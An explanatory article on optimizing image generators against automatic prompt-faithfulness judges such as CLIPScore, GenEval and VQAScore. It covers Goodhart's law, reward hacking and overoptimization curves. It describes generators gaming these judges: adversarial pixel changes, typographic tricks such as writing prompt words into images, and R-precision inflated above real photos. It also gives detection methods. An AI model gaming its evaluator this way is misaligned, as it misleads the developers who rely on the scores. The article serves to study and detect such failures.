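# When image generators are optimized for prompt-faithfulness scores: reward hacking, real gains and worn-out benchmarks

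## What are faithfulness scores, and what goes wrong when they become targets?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. The first ones appeared around 2016, and interest grew quickly after DALL-E in 2021 and later diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so two runs on the same prompt give different pictures, and one may match the prompt while the other does not.

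By 2023 these models had little trouble drawing a single common object, but they still struggled with compositional prompts, which combine objects with counts, attributes or relations. In *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), the strongest open model tested, IF-XL, drew a single requested object correctly in 97% of images but gave two objects their requested colors in only 35%. A typical error was swapping the two colors. No model put two objects in the requested arrangement more than 15% of the time.

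Developers need to count such errors over thousands of images, and paying people to check every image is slow and expensive. So they use faithfulness scores, which are computed automatically and measure how well an image matches its prompt. A judge is the model or pipeline that computes the score. Judges fall into three families, which can be compared on the prompt "a brown dog left of two white cups". *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls the separately checkable parts of a prompt atoms. This prompt has six: two objects, two colors, the number two and the relation "left of". Suppose a generator gets five of them right but draws three cups.

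### Embedding similarity

OpenAI released CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network, in 2021. It was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web to produce similar outputs from the two networks for true pairs and dissimilar outputs for mismatched ones. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used the similarity between the outputs to grade machine-written captions for photographs. To grade image generators, researchers use the prompt as the caption.

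The image network reduces the picture to a vector v of 512 numbers. The text network does the same with the sentence "A photo depicts a brown dog left of two white cups", which gives a vector c. The score depends on the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (|c| |v|)

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, and the factor stretches that range to about 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.32 becomes a score of 0.80.

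CLIPScore is quick to compute and works for any prompt, but it combines all six atoms into one similarity score. The picture with three cups may score almost as well as a correct one, and you can't tell from the score that the cups are the problem. When Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on pairs of captions that differed in a single noun, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle", it ranked the true caption higher 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human study in *GenEval* showed that it is less reliable for counts and positions.

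### Detector rules

GenEval replaces the overall similarity score with explicit checks. Its main component is an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it recognizes and gives it a class name and a confidence score. The detector, Mask2Former, also marks which pixels belong to each object. It was trained on COCO, a photo collection with 80 object classes. GenEval's 553 prompts cover six tasks and use only objects from those classes.

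| Task | Prompts | Template | Condition for a correct image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a [object] | The detector finds the object |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a [object A] and a [object B] | The detector finds both |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of [two, three or four] [object]s | The number of detections matches |
| Colors | 94 | a photo of a [color] [object] | CLIP picks the named color |
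| Position | 100 | a photo of a [object A] [position] a [object B] | The box centers lie the right way round |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a [color A] [object A] and a [color B] [object B] | CLIP picks the right color for each object |

No template joins a count to colors and a position, so the dog and its cups would not occur in GenEval, but the checks cover every atom of the prompt. The pipeline first keeps all boxes with a confidence above 0.3 and looks for a dog and a cup. For counting it raises the threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to put surplus, low-confidence boxes around groups of similar objects. Three confident cups fail this check. For color, the pipeline crops the picture to one object's box, paints the background gray, and lets CLIP compare the crop with "a photo of a brown dog", "a photo of a white dog" and so on through ten colors; the closest text wins.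 For position it compares the horizontal centers x of the boxes, with a margin that depends on their widths w. The dog is left of a cup if

x_dog < x_cup − 0.1 × (w_dog + w_cup).

If a dog is 200 pixels wide and a cup is 60 pixels wide, their centers must be more than 26 pixels apart. An image scores 1 if it passes every check for its prompt and 0 otherwise. GenEval uses four images per prompt, averages the scores within each task, and then averages the six tasks with equal weight.

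Ghosh and colleagues chose the thresholds by comparing GenEval's results with 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. Raising the counting threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, for instance, increased Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) from 0.37 to 0.65. Across all tasks, GenEval agreed with the annotators on 83% of images, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. CLIPScore, with a pass mark tuned for each task, agreed with the annotators on 80%. It did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and single colors, but clearly worse on counting (73% versus 82%) and position (68% versus 82%).

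The researchers measured this agreement only on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL and a web search for real pictures. Even on those images, they found recurring mistakes. The color check misjudges objects with holes, and the detector merges overlapping objects of the same kind into one box and makes errors on clip art. The rules also leave much of the picture unchecked, so an image of three books and two laptops passes for "a book and a laptop".

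### Question answering

The third family uses visual question answering (VQA), in which a model receives an image and a question and returns an answer. *TIFA* (2023) introduced a judge that works in two stages. A language model first splits the prompt into questions with expected answers: is there a dog (yes), what color is it (brown), are there cups (yes), how many (two), what color are they (white), is the dog left of the cups (yes). A VQA model then answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match:

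TIFA = (number of answers that match) / (number of questions)

The picture with three cups gets 5/6, or 0.83, and the list of answers shows which atom failed. The accompanying benchmark has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 ready-made questions. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), or DSG, also scores a picture by its share of correct answers, but it derives the questions from a graph of the prompt's objects, attributes and relations. The graph records which questions depend on others; for example, whether the dog is brown only matters if there is a dog.

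VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), drops the decomposition. It inserts the whole prompt into one question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no.", and reads off how probable the word "Yes" is as the model's answer. If z_w is the number the model assigns to each possible next word w before converting these numbers to probabilities, then

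VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question) = exp(z_Yes) / Σ_w exp(z_w).

The result is a number between 0 and 1, fine-grained enough to rank even flawed images, but it no longer shows why an image scored low. Both designs also make mistakes. Kamath and colleagues ran them with the same VQA model on human-labeled images for a set of newer, harder prompts. A correct image outscored an incorrect one 92.4% of the time with VQAScore and 91.6% of the time with TIFA.

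### From measuring to optimizing

If a metric gets one comparison in twelve wrong, the errors do little harm to an average over hundreds of prompts unless something selects for them. Optimization does, because it favors high scores whether or not they are correct. Developers commonly optimize for these scores in four ways.

The simplest way to optimize for a faithfulness score is to generate several images and keep the best-scoring one. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) describes doing this with three to nine candidates per prompt, using VQAScore to choose. The method raised human ratings and requires no access to the generator's internals. Another way is to search over prompts by rewording the request, generating again, and keeping the wording that scores best. These searches can run for several rounds and combine different edits. *RAISE* (2026) reports a GenEval score of 0.94 for an evolutionary search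 that checks candidates against the prompt's requirements, without retraining the generator.

The third way is to follow the judge's gradient. Neural networks compute CLIPScore and VQAScore, so a program can calculate how each pixel, or each weight of the generator, would have to change to raise the score. GenEval's pass-or-fail verdict provides no such gradient. The fourth way, reinforcement learning, doesn't need the judge's gradient. The generator produces images, the judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites a conjecture from earlier work that gradient methods exploit judges more readily because they have direct access to the direction in which the score rises.

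Selection can only return pictures that the generator would have produced anyway, even if rarely, while gradients and reinforcement learning can lead to pictures that the original model would practically never produce.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. The familiar version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this, and each has a counterpart in image generation.

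**Regressional.** The judge's score is the true quality plus some error, so selecting for the score also selects for lucky errors. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, the expected true quality of an image with score m is

average + (m − average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the scores' errors vary as much as the images' quality, an image that scores two points above average can be expected to be only one point better than average. So the highest-scoring of nine dog pictures is probably good, but not as good as its VQAScore suggests. This effect alone never makes it harmful to choose from more images.

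**Extremal failure** occurs when strong optimization produces images unlike any used to check the judge. GenEval's thresholds suit pictures from 2023. The detector may assign very high confidence to two flat white cup shapes on an empty background for reasons unrelated to what a person would call a cup. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the shift from regressional to extremal failure with the shift from interpolation to extrapolation, and notes that it can happen with little or no warning.

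In the **causal** form, score and quality are correlated in ordinary images because of how those images are produced, but an intervention can change one without changing the other. For example, a generator may raise its CLIP similarity by writing the words "brown dog" into the picture without drawing a dog. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't help students learn.

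In the **adversarial** case, a second party with its own goal reacts to the measure. For image generators, the most natural example is a developer who wants a high ranking and trains on prompts built from the benchmark's templates, whether or not users write such prompts.

How bad the outcome gets depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, with long tails favoring harm. A judge that is often slightly wrong may therefore be a safer target than one that is nearly always right but gives top scores to some rare kind of nonsensical image.

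### Reward hacking, saturation and drift

The reward is the score that training is designed to raise. Reward hacking means raising that score by exploiting the judge's errors while what it stands for gets worse or does not improve. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite a narrower formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which the true reward (what the score stands for) must fall. The wider definition fits image scores better, since a gain on GenEval is misleading even if the pictures are merely no better than before. Neither definition requires intent, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

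The phrase "what the reward stands for" is ambiguous. A generator might learn to draw a brown dog with five legs to the left of two white cups. If the picture shows everything in the prompt, the faithfulness score is strictly speaking right, but the picture is still bad in a way the score doesn't measure. Most researchers count this as reward hacking too, because developers use the score as a stand-in for good pictures in general. When reading results, it helps to distinguish this case from one where the judge gets faithfulness wrong, since a judge with fewer errors would fix only the latter.

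Two other problems can look like reward hacking. Saturation occurs when models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them, which can happen through honest progress. Benchmark drift is growing disagreement between a fixed judge and human raters as generated images change over the years. Drift can happen even when no one optimizes against the judge, and unlike hacking, it can make scores too low. Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval underrates recent generators.

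### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much optimization pressure is too much for language models. They worked with reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the "gold" score. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

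They expressed the pressure as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's output distribution has moved from the original one. For best-of-N selection it follows from N alone:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of 9 comes to about 1.3 units, the best of 1,000 to 5.9, and the best of 60,000 to 10. As the pressure grew, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, two formulas fitted the results:

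Best-of-N selection: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the first formula's peak at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the point where the gain reaches zero, the optimized model is worse than the initial model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it on a run up to N = 60,000.

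The researchers connect the two constants to Goodhart's law. The regressional effect lowers α, and they attribute β, the term that bends the curve down, mostly to extremal failure. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the original during training, worked like stopping early. It kept the model closer to the original without improving the gold score at that distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

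More recent work relates the safe distance to the amount of data used to train the proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Pushing K beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks a loss. Doubling the useful K therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons. The law closely fit the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model labeled up to 300,000 comparisons.

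Both studies used text, and in both the "true" score came from another model. Their constants cannot carry over to images, and the data law has no obvious meaning for GenEval's rules, which were not trained on preferences. It is reasonable to expect the same shape of curve with image judges. If it holds there, we can't tell from a steadily climbing reward during training whether the true score is still rising or has passed its peak and begun to fall.

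### How researchers detect hacking

Finding the peak requires a measurement that was not used in the optimization. The easiest option is a held-out judge, used only for evaluation and never for selection or training. Hong and colleagues trained the open generator Janus-Pro on one reward at a time and tracked eight metrics. When the reward was Grounding DINO, an object detector, the detector's score rose steadily while measures of human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. VQAScore, which is also meant to measure faithfulness, showed no consistent upward trend.

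A held-out judge can miss the same flaws as the training judge, however. Hong and colleagues also collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible structural defects and one that had none. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and a fine-tuned language-model judge did so in 149. If either had been used to check the other, most of these defects would have gone unnoticed. Agreement between two judges is better evidence when they work in different ways, as a detector and a VQA model do.

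Researchers also track quality and diversity directly. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) estimates how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, without regard to prompts. To check diversity, researchers compare several images generated from one prompt and see whether they have become near-copies of each other. Hong and colleagues note this loss of diversity in earlier gradient-based training.

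Human raters remain the reference, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. Kamath and colleagues asked separately whether an image matches the prompt and whether its objects are well formed, so that raters would not count a malformed dog as a missing one. Three people judged each image, and all three agreed in 85% of cases. Cost limits how often researchers can collect human ratings. Ghosh and colleagues paid $3,600 for 6,000 annotations covering only two generators and one set of retrieved pictures, and a training run can produce dozens of intermediate models.

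## What happened when early systems optimized CLIP scores?

Researchers trained and graded a generator with the same model several years before CLIP. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *AttnGAN*, built a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. They added a matching model that turns an image and a sentence into vectors and compares them, much as CLIP does. After training it on real photos and their captions, they made its output part of the generator's loss, the quantity that training tries to lower:

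L = L_GAN + λ × L_match

L_GAN falls as the discriminator mistakes generated pictures for real ones more often, and L_match falls as the matching model pairs pictures with their captions more reliably. λ sets the weight of L_match.

### R-precision and the white snow

Xu and colleagues used a score called R-precision to test whether the pictures followed their captions. It compares each generated image with the caption that produced it and 99 random ones, and counts how often the right caption is the most similar. Guessing would give 1%. The matching model used in training also computed these similarities.

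On a dataset of bird photos, R-precision was 10% without the matching loss, 35% with λ = 1, 59% with λ = 5 and 64% with λ = 10. The Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety that ignores captions, stopped improving at λ = 1 and fell slightly, from 4.35 to 4.29, at λ = 10. Xu and colleagues took the rise in R-precision as evidence of more faithful images, although some of the birds had several heads. They may have been partly right, but their test couldn't distinguish better birds from birds that suited the matching model.

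Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, ran the same test on real photographs from COCO. The photographs reached an R-precision of only 68.6%, even though people had written the captions to describe them. AttnGAN's images reached 83.8% and those of a later system, DM-GAN, reached 91.9%, although nobody would mistake either system's images for photographs.

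Hinz and colleagues suspected that the generators had overfitted to the matching model. They noticed that captions mentioning snow or skiing tended to produce very white images, while "surf" and "beach" produced very blue ones and "grass" very green ones. Such a background may be enough to identify the right caption among 100 if the other 99 describe unrelated scenes, such as giraffes or bedrooms. A real photo of a skier is less uniformly white because the skier covers part of the snow.

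They also scored the images with an object detector that had not been used in training. It found the objects mentioned in the captions in 75% of the real photographs, averaged over object classes, but in only 26% of AttnGAN's images and 33% of DM-GAN's. The detector relied heavily on texture, so it could mistake a striped blob for a zebra.

The inflation made R-precision useless for measuring how close any GAN's images came to real photos, but the metric still gave some indication of which GAN was better. When 200 people chose the best of five systems' images for each of 5,000 captions, their ranking matched R-precision's except at the top, where they preferred Hinz and colleagues' own OP-GAN to DM-GAN.

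The obvious fix was to score images with a different model. In 2021, *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* tested generators on word combinations missing from their training data, such as "blue petal", and computed R-precision with CLIP. *DSE-GAN* (2022) also switched to CLIP, because many systems had used AttnGAN's encoders in training and reported scores well above those of real images. But this fix only works while nobody trains on CLIP, and *StyleT2I* (2022) already combined a CLIP-guided training loss with R-precision from a fine-tuned CLIP.

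### Searching for images with CLIP

After CLIP's release, people found that they could turn text into pictures without training a text-to-image model at all. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, described one of the best-known recipes. VQGAN is a network that can decode a compact code into an image. The program starts from some code, decodes it, computes the CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt, and follows the gradient back to the code to find a small change that raises the similarity. Then it repeats the cycle. BigSleep did the same with BigGAN, a GAN trained on photos of 1,000 kinds of object. If g(ξ) is the image that the generator makes from the code ξ, both programs look for

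max over ξ of s(prompt, g(ξ)),

where s is the cosine between CLIP's text and image vectors.

Crowson and colleagues reported that their method produced images of better visual quality than several purpose-built models, including OpenAI's diffusion model GLIDE. OpenAI had released only a small version of GLIDE, with 300 million parameters and trained on filtered data, so the result is presumably little evidence about the full model.

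The trouble with this kind of search is that an image can gain similarity without gaining any of the requested content. An image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 color values x_i. If a program shifts each of them by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the similarity, the small gains add up:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ε × Σ_i |∂s/∂x_i|

If moving a single value across its whole range changed the cosine by 0.0001 on average, shifting every value by 1% of the range would add about 0.2, half the span of cosines that CLIPScore normally works with. The 0.0001 figure is invented and the approximation holds only for small shifts, but the example shows why the number of pixels matters. No single shift creates a recognizable shape, and all of them together may look like faint noise or be invisible. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

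Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on CLIP in *FuseDream*. They applied the one-step attack described above to a natural photo and got a nearly identical photo with a much higher CLIP score. Searching through a GAN's codes can also raise the score without producing the requested image, even though the GAN can't add arbitrary noise. When Liu and colleagues started from BigGAN's picture of a dog and optimized for "A photo of a cat", the score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, slightly changed in color.

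Their remedy, AugCLIP, averages the score over randomly altered copies of the image:

AugCLIP(prompt, x) = average of s(prompt, x′) over random alterations x′ of x

The alterations shift, resize and recolor the image or cut out a piece of it. A cat is still recognizable after most of these changes, but a pattern tuned to exact pixel positions usually stops working, and it would have to work on most copies to raise the average score. Averaging also smooths the score, which leaves fewer steep directions to exploit. With AugCLIP as the target, the dog soon became a white cat. Ordinary CLIP similarity rose about as much as it had before, so no one could have told the cat from the discolored dog by CLIP score alone.

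FuseDream draws 10,000 random codes, keeps up to 15 with the highest AugCLIP scores, and optimizes a mixture of them. Liu and colleagues then measured R-precision twice, once with AttnGAN's old matching model and once with CLIP.

| Images | Optimized for | R-precision, AttnGAN's matching model | R-precision, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 68.6% | 82.8% |
| AttnGAN | Matching model | 83.0% | 65.7% |
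| DM-GAN | Matching model | 91.9% | 65.5% |
| BigSleep | CLIP | 28.8% | 91.9% |
| FuseDream | AugCLIP | 66.1% | 98.5% |

Every system scores higher than the real photographs on the scoring model it optimized and lower on the other. FuseDream comes close to the photographs on the matching model, which it never used, while BigSleep scores far lower. This is good evidence that averaging over altered copies led to more faithful pictures. FuseDream's 98.5% on CLIP is still inflated, since its images probably don't match COCO captions better than the photographs do.

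### GLIDE's comparison with human raters

Diffusion models gave CLIP many more chances to steer. At each step, a diffusion model looks at a noisy image x_t and predicts the average μ and the variance Σ of the slightly cleaner image that should come next. CLIP guidance moves that average in the direction that raises the similarity to the caption c:

μ_guided = μ(x_t, c) + s × Σ(x_t, c) × ∇(f(x_t) · g(c))

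Here f and g are CLIP's image and text networks, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image, and the guidance scale s sets how strongly CLIP steers generation. Ordinary CLIP models are trained only on clean images, not the half-finished ones produced during diffusion, so early CLIP-guided diffusion programs needed image alterations and extra loss terms to produce anything recognizable. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) instead trained CLIP models on noisy images, which gave equal or better pictures without these additions.

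They compared CLIP guidance with a method that needs no judge. In classifier-free guidance, the generator itself predicts the noise ε in the image twice, with the caption and with an empty text ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε(x_t, ∅) + s × (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅))

Setting s = 1 gives the normal prediction, and s = 3 triples the caption's influence on it. Nichol and colleagues prepared the model by fine-tuning it with 20% of the captions replaced by empty text.

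Using their model with 3.5 billion parameters and captions from COCO, they increased the scales of CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance and plotted the CLIP score against FID, the distance between generated and real images. CLIP guidance did clearly better on this plot, raising the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. On two other plots of image quality and diversity, which did not take the caption into account, classifier-free guidance was as good or better almost everywhere.

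Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score, so they asked people to compare pairs of images. Raters chose the image that matched the caption better or, in a separate question, the one that looked more photorealistic. A tie counted as half a win for each image. The researchers first used such ratings to find the best guidance scale for each method, 2 for CLIP guidance and 3 for classifier-free guidance. They then collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted them to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

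| Method | Elo, caption match | Elo, photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

The CLIP score wrongly ranked CLIP guidance above classifier-free guidance. Classifier-free guidance led by 82 Elo points on caption match, which means it should win about 62% of comparisons between the two. On photorealism, it should win about 71%.

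CLIP guidance still made images more faithful to their captions, and it should beat unguided sampling on caption match about 69% of the time. It hardly made them more realistic, with an expected win rate of 52%. The human rating rose, but by less than the CLIP score suggested in comparison with the other method. These results are for a guidance scale of 2, which raters liked best, but someone choosing the scale by CLIP score would have had no reason to stop there.

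Nichol and colleagues guided image generation with a large CLIP trained on noisy images and scored the results with a different, smaller public CLIP. But the two models had the same training objective, and half of the larger model's training images came from the dataset used to train the smaller one. The smaller CLIP was therefore a poor held-out judge, presumably because the two shared many errors.

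The human ratings show that the CLIP score was misleading, but they do not prove that adversarial examples were the reason. CLIP guidance might also have strengthened features that do go with a caption, such as white backgrounds for snow, beyond the point where it matters to people. The dog example in FuseDream supports the adversarial explanation for GAN searches, and both effects may well have occurred in GLIDE.

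### Written words and word order

People can also see and exploit some of CLIP's errors without using gradients, including one that comes from its ability to recognize writing. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes single units in CLIP's image network that respond to a concept in several forms. One unit responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$". By triggering it with that string, the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it could recognize writing and suggested testing whether this could mislead the model, according to the paper's credits.

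OpenAI called these "typographic attacks" and reported that photographs of handwritten text can work too. In its best-known example, quoted in HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021), CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod because it had a paper label reading "iPod".

AugCLIP offers little protection against a generator that raises its score by writing the prompt into the picture. A word in large letters is still legible after a small shift or a change of color, so it raises the score on most of the altered copies. Later scoring models have a similar problem. For example, written numbers can make a VQA model miscount objects.

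CLIP is also weak at the distinctions that make compositional prompts difficult. *LLMScore* (2023) cites tests in which CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, performed no better than chance at identifying which attribute belongs to which object, how objects relate, and the correct word order of a caption. CLIP can usually tell a motorcycle from a bicycle. But "a brown dog left of two white cups" and "a white dog left of two brown cups" contain the same words, and if CLIP gives both captions nearly the same similarity to an image, its gradient hardly pushes the image toward the right one, however long the optimization runs.

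FuseDream's failures fit this account. A prompt for a dog near a boat produced a boat with a sail that looked like a dog, and "a butterfly near a boat" produced only the butterfly. Because the AugCLIP score did not prevent objects from blending, Liu and colleagues had to generate two images and paste one into the other to get separate objects, with an extra loss term to hide the seam.

### DALL-E's reranking

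The first DALL-E used CLIP less directly. It generated images as sequences of discrete codes without CLIP, then used CLIP to rank the finished images and showed users only the highest-ranked. For the sample pages in *GLIDE*, Nichol and colleagues generated 512 DALL-E images per prompt and kept CLIP's top 16.

Human ratings show the effect of the ranking. Raters compared GLIDE, using classifier-free guidance and no reranking, with DALL-E at two sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes the output more varied).

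| DALL-E setting | GLIDE preferred, caption match | GLIDE preferred, photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, no reranking | 83% | 91% |
| Temperature 1.0, reranked | 71% | 89% |
| Temperature 0.85, no reranking | 80% | 84% |
| Temperature 0.85, reranked | 69% | 87% |

Reranking raised DALL-E's caption-match results by 11 or 12 percentage points, as judged by people who never saw a CLIP score. It made little difference to photorealism, with a small gain at one temperature and a small loss at the other. CLIP seems to have been a useful measure of faithfulness as long as it was only used to choose among ordinary DALL-E images.

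Reranking applies weaker pressure than gradient guidance because it can only pick from images DALL-E already generates. If a pixel pattern that completely fools CLIP appears in only one in a billion DALL-E images, the chance of finding it among 512 samples is about one in two million. Selection can still favor errors that are common among a generator's images, such as a background in the color the caption names. How fast those errors add up as the number of candidates grows is a statistical question. Reranking also takes far more computation, since most of the 512 images are discarded.

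### What replaced CLIP guidance

After the comparison, Nichol and colleagues used classifier-free guidance for the rest of their samples. The large diffusion models that followed, including DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, also adopted it, and *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats CLIP guidance mainly as the option that Nichol and colleagues rejected for GLIDE. Newer generators have since displaced most of these models. Developers now tend to optimize for faithfulness during training or by choosing among finished images, often using detectors or VQA models to score them.

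CLIP stayed in use, so the inflation of its scores has continued. Stable Diffusion's early versions process the prompt with CLIP's text network, so the generator and the CLIP score share a component even though nobody trained the generator to raise the score. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's images got a higher CLIP-based R-precision than the original photographs and attributed this to the shared network. The researchers then retrained the model on better captions, and the inflated score barely reflected the improvement. R-precision rose only from 92.8% to 93.8%, while the share of images that people accepted as following the prompt without major deformities rose from 29% to 48%.

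Researchers still publish CLIP scores. *Golden RPG* (2026) reports one for a method that handles compositional prompts. It also reports a test that swaps two attribute words in each prompt and counts how often the image is closer to the original prompt than to the swapped one. The test addresses the right weakness, but it uses CLIP to measure closeness, so a low result may be due to either the generator or CLIP.

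## How much does choosing the best of N images gain?

Best-of-N selection, which OpenAI used with CLIP and the first DALL-E, leaves the generator unchanged, so the result depends on how often the generator produces a correct image and how well the judge recognizes one.

### With a perfect judge

The usual measure of what a generator can achieve in several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled images is correct. Suppose each image for a prompt is correct with probability p, independently of the others. One image is wrong with probability 1 − p, and all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so

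pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A perfect judge picks a correct image whenever there is one, so this is also the highest success rate that selection can reach. If p is 20%, the rate is 59% with four images and 97% with 16.

The formula only works prompt by prompt. A generator that succeeds 40% of the time on half of its prompts and never on the other half also averages 20%, but generating more images cannot take it above 50%. *SANA 1.5* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on language models in which the share of problems solved at least once grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. One would expect such slow growth when the easy problems are solved early and the rest need far more attempts.

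### With a judge that makes mistakes

Now suppose that 20% of images are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct images and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 images, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so a randomly chosen accepted image has a 69% chance (18/26) of being correct. Generating more images makes it more likely that the judge accepts at least one, but the chance that an accepted image is correct stays at 69%.

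| Images generated | Success with a perfect judge | Success with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 49% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 69% |

The last column assumes that the program picks a rejected image at random if the judge accepts none. In general, if the judge accepts a share a of correct images and a share b of wrong ones, the ceiling is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

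Wrong acceptances matter most here. Accepting every correct image would raise the ceiling only from 69% to 71%, while cutting wrong acceptances from 10% to 1% would raise it to 96%. If only 2% of the images for a hard prompt are correct, the ceiling with the same judge drops to 16%, so selection helps least where the generator is weakest.

This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one image to the next, but some errors affect every candidate for a prompt. For example, *GenAI-Bench* shows VQAScore treating "two shoes" as two pairs of shoes. A judge with that problem will give the wrong image the highest score however many candidates there are.

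### When the judge gives a score

Most judges give a score, and selection takes the top one. If the scores and the true quality of the images follow a joint normal distribution, the expected quality of the selected image is

average + ρ × σ × m_N

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among images for the prompt, ρ is the correlation between score and quality, and m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. That maximum is 0.85 for three images, 1.49 for nine, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. As long as ρ is positive, the gain keeps growing with N, but more and more slowly.

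It can reverse if the highest scores belong to a rare kind of mistake. Suppose again that 20% of images are correct, but another 1% are wrong in a way that earns a higher score than any correct image. The judge ranks everything else properly. Selection then succeeds if the N images include a correct one and none of the misleading ones:

success = 0.99^N − 0.79^N

This peaks at 83% with 14 images and falls to 37% with 100. Beyond 160, the selected image is more likely to be wrong than one picked at random. A yes-or-no judge that accepted the misleading images would do less damage, because it would rank them no higher than the correct images it accepts.

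There is a limit to how far selection can move the output distribution. Gao and colleagues calculated this shift, the KL divergence, from N alone. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that their formula gives only an upper bound:

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At best, selection returns the better one every time, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to exact when the same output almost never appears twice among the N and no scores tie. Beirami and colleagues proved the bound for models with finitely many possible outputs and note that later work extended it to continuous outputs, such as images from diffusion models.

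The bound on the divergence is 2.5 for 32 images and 6.6 for 2,048. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee a good result. In the example with the misleading 1%, the divergence is at most 5.2 for 500 images, yet fewer than one selected image in 100 is correct.

### Human ratings after reranking

*GenAI-Bench* provides the most direct test of selection, because people rated every candidate image. For each of 800 prompts written by professional designers, the researchers generated nine images with DALL-E 3 and nine with SDXL, an open version of Stable Diffusion. Three annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 ("does not match at all") to 5 ("matches exactly"). With these 43,200 ratings, the researchers could look up the average rating of the images any judge would have selected.

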